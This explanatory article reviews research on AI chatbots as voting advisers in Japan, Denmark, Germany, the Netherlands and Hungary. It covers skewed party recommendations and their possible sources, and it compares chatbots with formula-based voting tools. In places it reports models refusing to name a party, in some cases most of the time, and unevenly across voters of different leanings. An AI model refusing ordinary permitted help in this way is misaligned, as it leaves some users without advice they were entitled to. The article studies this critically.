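Voting advice websites, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer, compare a voter's answers with the positions of the parties. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use a formula that works in much the same way:

$$\text{match with party } j = -\sum_i w_i \, |x_i - z_{ij}|$$

Here $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the party's position, and $w_i$ is how important the issue is to the voter. A perfect match scores 0, and disagreement on important issues lowers the score most. In this invented example, positions run from 1 to 11.

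| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Less immigration | 5 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Growth before climate | 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Party A scores −10 and Party B scores −23, so the website would recommend Party A.

A chatbot has no fixed formula, so it may compare the parties issue by issue or just name the party that its training text connects most strongly with the voter's views. If most articles about restricting immigration mention Party B, the chatbot may recommend Party B to this voter, even though Party A is closer on all three issues.

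Skewed text can also reach a chatbot through live search. Training data usually end months before an election, while many people turn to voting tools only days before they vote, as the University of Amsterdam (2025) points out. A chatbot with search can look up the latest manifestos and news, but this favours parties with many open, up-to-date pages.

### Japan's snap election

The campaign for Japan's election of 8 February 2026 lasted only 13 days, and the parties released their manifestos days before the vote. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested chatbot advice during the final week. They studied the part of the election in which people voted for one of eleven parties instead of a candidate.

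Each invented voter had a gender, a region and an urban or rural home. Most also had a left-leaning or right-leaning view on one of 12 issues, which the prompt described as the voter's most important issue. Including a version with no policy view, there were 25 policy conditions. Combined with two genders, two kinds of area and 11 regions, these gave 1,100 profiles per model per day. Four models answered on seven days and a fifth on five, for a total of 36,300 profiles. The prompt told the model to search the web and put the name of one party on the first line.

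The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched X. Policy views affected their recommendations far more than anything else. Supporting an amendment to Japan's pacifist constitution raised recommendations of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) by 50 to 68 percentage points, and opposing it raised recommendations of the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 points. Miyazaki and Hall put the effect of policy views at 50 to 98 points and that of demographics at 0.5 to 7. Both ranges are slightly too narrow, since some policy views had much smaller effects and one regional difference reached 9 points. The contrast is still clear, and voters would presumably want advice based on policy.

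The table shows how many percentage points each left-leaning view added to Communist recommendations, compared with profiles that had no policy view.

| Voter's view | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok without X | Grok with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 34 | 85 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | 54 | 66 | 37 | 97 | 98 |
| No increase in defence spending | 58 | 66 | 70 | 74 | 87 |
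| Replace nuclear power | 75 | 28 | 32 | 91 | 67 |
| Separate surnames in marriage | 9 | 48 | 44 | 28 | 46 |
| Cooperation with China | 1 | 60 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| No consumption tax on food | 5 | −7 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| More foreign workers | 1 | −7 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

All five models leaned heavily towards the Communists on several issues. Yet whenever the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party shared it, most often the Social Democratic Party and frequently Reiwa, another left-wing party. Most strangely, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini moved voters who favoured stronger ties with China to the Communists, even though the Communists had told a newspaper that they neither agreed nor disagreed with strengthening ties, and two other parties were more clearly in favour.

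The pattern doesn't extend to every left-leaning view. Six parties wanted to permanently cut or abolish the consumption tax, and voters who wanted to end the tax on food got almost no extra Communist recommendations. The models, GPT-5 Mini in particular, often recommended the LDP to voters who wanted more foreign workers, perhaps because their profile mentioned companies going bankrupt for lack of staff.

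The prompt probably made the concentration look stronger than it is. One view on one issue often leaves several parties tied, and the model could name only one party. A model with a slight preference for the Communists could pick them in every tie and reach nearly 100%. This doesn't explain why models from three companies broke so many ties the same way.

### Advice without policy views, and with posts from X

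When the profile included no policy view, the models did not uniformly lean left. GPT-4o Mini and the two versions of Grok recommended the LDP 41% to 50% of the time and the Communists less than 2%. GPT-5 Mini refused to choose in 55% of cases and Gemini in 66%. GPT-5 Mini was a partial exception in that, when it did name a party, it chose the Communists about 16% of the time and the LDP about 10%.

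All five models recommended the right-wing party Sanseito and Takahiro Anno's Team Mirai too rarely in these tests relative to the two parties' election results. The training data for GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini ended before Team Mirai existed, which may partly explain why they recommended it too rarely, although both models could search for it.

Grok's recommendations moved slightly left when it searched X as well as the web, even though Americans often regard X as right-leaning. Reiwa gained 1.9 percentage points and the Social Democrats 0.6, while the LDP lost 1.4 and the Communists 1.0. Miyazaki and Hall suggest that candidates of all kinds use X in Japan, where it is the most popular social network. That could explain why the advice didn't move right, but not why it moved left. The shift is tiny compared with the effect of a voter's policy views.

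### The open party newspaper

Miyazaki and Hall trace the Communist recommendations to the sources chatbots can access. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, on a fully open website, while major Japanese newspapers restrict AI crawlers. Hall (2026), in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, adds that the newspapers Asahi and Nikkei have sued the AI search company Perplexity. On this account, chatbots take in more of the party's own material than independent reporting and wrongly treat some of it as journalism.

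The links in GPT-5 Mini's answers support this explanation. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the leading type of source in 42% of its answers, and national newspapers in only 13%. Grok's links fit it poorly. The web-only version of Grok cited national newspapers most, with Nikkei first and the Communist site second, but it had some of the strongest Communist leanings in the experiment. Any barriers Nikkei had put up did not stop Grok from citing it. Gemini included links in only 0.1% of its answers, too few to show which sources it used.

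To test whether models mistake party pages for news, the researchers had four models label 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times each, with search on and off. The models labelled newspapers and broadcasters correctly almost every time. Hall writes that they often labelled the Communist site as independent journalism. Mistakes on party pages were rare overall, though. The 11 party pages and four models made 44 combinations in each search setting, and a model chose "news" more than half the time in only two of them.

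*Akahata* is also a hard case. It has a masthead, news articles and signed editorials, so calling it a newspaper is not clearly wrong, but a voter needs to know which party owns it. The labelling test also doesn't show that a model gives a page more weight in its advice after labelling it as news.

American chatbots have a similar problem with sources. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Voters may not do better with an ordinary search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines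 and cited state-linked media at largely similar rates.

### The same questions with search switched off

Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment on 11 March, after the election, with four of the models. They gave each model the 1,100 profiles twice, once with search and once without. If live search had caused the Communist recommendations, they should have disappeared when search was off.

Without search, left-leaning views still raised Communist recommendations in all four models. The effect was as large as with search, or slightly larger, for GPT-4o Mini and the web-only Grok, but much smaller for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A week later the researchers tested more powerful models. The table gives the average effect of a left-leaning view on Communist recommendations, in percentage points.

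| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

Without search, a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 96 of 100 requests. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only 100 profiles per setting, and four of those had no policy view. Still, the effect was nearly the same with and without search.

Live search therefore can't be the main cause for most of these models. Their training alone is enough to produce the pattern. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) attributes the results to the sources models can access. That claim is too strong if "sources" means the pages models look up while answering. Search may well have added to the effect for GPT-5 Mini, which relied most on party websites and leaned less towards the Communists without them.

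*Akahata* could still have influenced the models through their training data. An open website is as easy to collect for training as it is to search, and many news sites block training crawlers. But nobody has published a count of *Akahata* articles in these models' training data. The models could also have learned the association from ordinary news reports that quote Communists whenever the constitution comes up.

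Researchers could measure how much retrieval adds by leaving search on but blocking the party's website from the results. To test the effect of training, they would need a retraining experiment like those described earlier, with *Akahata* as the added text.

### Over-recommended parties in Denmark

A Danish team gave chatbots no background information, so they had to answer from their training data alone. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues collected the answers in February and March 2026, around a general election, from models in the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes the two parts of the study.

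In the first part, the models responded to statements from questionnaires that Danish candidates fill in. Their answers placed all of them at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and a green party called The Alternative. In the second, the researchers built fictitious voters from the candidates' own answers and asked the models to recommend parties to them. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

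A general lean to the left can't explain this, because Liberal Alliance, a party on the right, also gained. The models seem instead to have defaulted to a few parties for each part of the spectrum and passed over similar ones, although all three of the neglected parties are right of centre.

Brandl says that outsiders can't see why a chatbot recommends a party, and that most chatbots learn mainly from English-language, typically American, sources. It is therefore unclear how much they have learned about Danish politics. Gaps in what they learned could plausibly explain the skewed recommendations, and researchers could test this by asking the same models to state each party's positions. If a model described Venstre's policies correctly but never recommended the party, the cause would be something else.

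One advantage of the Danish profiles over the Japanese ones is that a candidate's questionnaire combines opinions on many issues. But candidates are probably more consistent and partisan than their voters.

### German voters and the AfD

Atkinson and Saproza used real rather than invented opinions, taken from a survey of 6,022 people after they had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's positions on taxes, immigration and climate, and how much each issue mattered to them. They compared its recommendations with the result of the formula above, using party positions from a survey of experts.

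Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, while the formula recommended it to 19% and about 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, versus 5% for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-market FDP, so Gemini usually agreed with the formula on the side of the political spectrum but not on the party.

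Atkinson and Saproza suggest three possible explanations, none of which they tested. The AfD may be better represented in the training data because it gets so much coverage. Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, or it may favour parties that take a strong stand in the voter's direction, like Party B in the example.

The advice was still often helpful. Gemini recommended the same party as the formula for just under 70% of respondents. If respondents had followed Gemini's advice, just over half would have switched to a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they voted for, and about 12% to one further away. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. But people also choose parties for many other reasons, so the party closest to them on these three issues isn't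 always the best choice.

Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch privacy regulator compared four chatbots with two voting advice websites and found a similar concentration (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at about 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA's at about 25%. Together with the German and Japanese results, this suggests that chatbots may favour the party they associate most strongly with each side, regardless of how many other parties share its views.

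Outdated information may also put newer parties at a disadvantage. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of opinions that exactly matched those of Hungarian parties. When the opinions matched those of Tisza, the main opposition party, ChatGPT never recommended it in ten attempts and Gemini did so once. When they matched those of the governing party, Fidesz, Gemini identified it all ten times. Both chatbots also discussed parties that weren't running, which suggests outdated information more than a political preference. Ten attempts are too few to estimate precise rates, but it is hard to dismiss ChatGPT's failure to suggest a party that went on to win two-thirds of the seats.

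### Better data and access to news

Hall proposes that election commissions or non-partisan organisations publish party positions in a standard form that chatbots can read. Europe's voting advice websites already collect such data, and one of them, Wahl-O-Mat, had more than 21 million users in 2021. Publishing positions this way would probably help parties like Team Mirai and Tisza, which may appear little in models' training data. It would also let a chatbot tell a voter that three parties share a position instead of picking one without explanation.

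Somebody still has to choose the questions and the matching rule. Researchers at the IT University of Copenhagen used a freedom of information request to obtain the algorithm behind *Kandidattesten*, a popular Danish voting tool, and tested the effects of changing its weights and using fewer than its 20 questions. NERDS (2026) reports that small changes to the weights could produce entirely different candidates from different parties. These choices matter because 45% of eligible voters said they had followed a voting tool's recommendation in past Danish elections. Researchers can rerun a formula to find its weak points, which is much harder to do with a chatbot.

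Party positions are also promises, and Hall wants chatbots to compare them with voting records and independent evidence. Chatbots need journalism to do that, so he favours negotiated access, such as licences or special feeds that pay publishers and let AI companies use their articles. He discloses consulting work for Meta, one of the companies that could benefit. Access to news would give voters better information, but the Japanese results give little reason to expect that it would stop chatbots from recommending the Communist Party. Grok already cited newspapers more than any other source, and several models leaned towards the party without searching.

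Other parties may respond by copying the Communists. Hall expects them to write web pages for chatbots, as they once learned to write for search engines. If all parties' websites were equally open, one party would lose its advantage, but campaign material could also fill the search results.

Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, written for Liberties, makes the stricter proposal that chatbots should stop giving personal voting advice unless they meet high standards of accuracy and consistency, and should send people to official or specialised websites instead. Before Spain's general election, chatbots mostly avoided recommending a party, with Grok and ChatGPT the most likely to express a preference, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026).

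Refusing to give advice also has drawbacks. In the Japanese test, GPT-5 Mini refused 21% of voters with right-leaning views and 16% of those with left-leaning ones, so right-leaning voters got less help. In Hungary, refusals often came with a detailed comparison that still favoured certain parties. In Germany, people with little interest in politics gained most from Gemini's advice, and they are the least likely to visit a voting advice website. Structured data with visible ties seems the best of these remedies, mainly because it could improve the advice without taking it away from these people.

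### Invented voters and real ones

Each Japanese profile stated one clear opinion in a single message and required the chatbot to name one party. Real voters might mention a party leader they dislike, ask about several issues or change their minds during the conversation. A chatbot may also remember earlier conversations. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in an American congressional election, it declined to recommend anyone and offered to compare the parties' positions with his values. The Japanese profiles might also have received more cautious answers without the instruction to put a party's name on the first line.

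The profiles also can't show how many voters would receive a Communist recommendation, because Miyazaki and Hall used equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning views and gave all 12 issues the same weight. If few people who ask chatbots for advice oppose changing the constitution, the 98-point effect on that issue applies to few of them. Surveys of what users ask would help, as would records of real conversations, if voters agreed to share them.

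Most importantly, invented voters can't follow or ignore the advice. The German respondents were real, but they never saw Gemini's recommendations. Miyazaki and Hall cite an experiment by Velez, Green and Sevi (2025) in which chatbot voting tools informed young unaligned voters but rarely swayed them. The election results don't suggest a large effect either. Japan's Communists hold about 0.9% of lower house seats, and Tisza won easily in Hungary.

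A small effect could still matter in a close race. If 5% of voters asked a chatbot and one in ten of them switched party because of the answer, 0.5% of all votes would change. These switches would largely cancel out unless most of the advice favoured the same party. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign real voters to use a chatbot, a voting advice website or neither, and then ask them how they voted.
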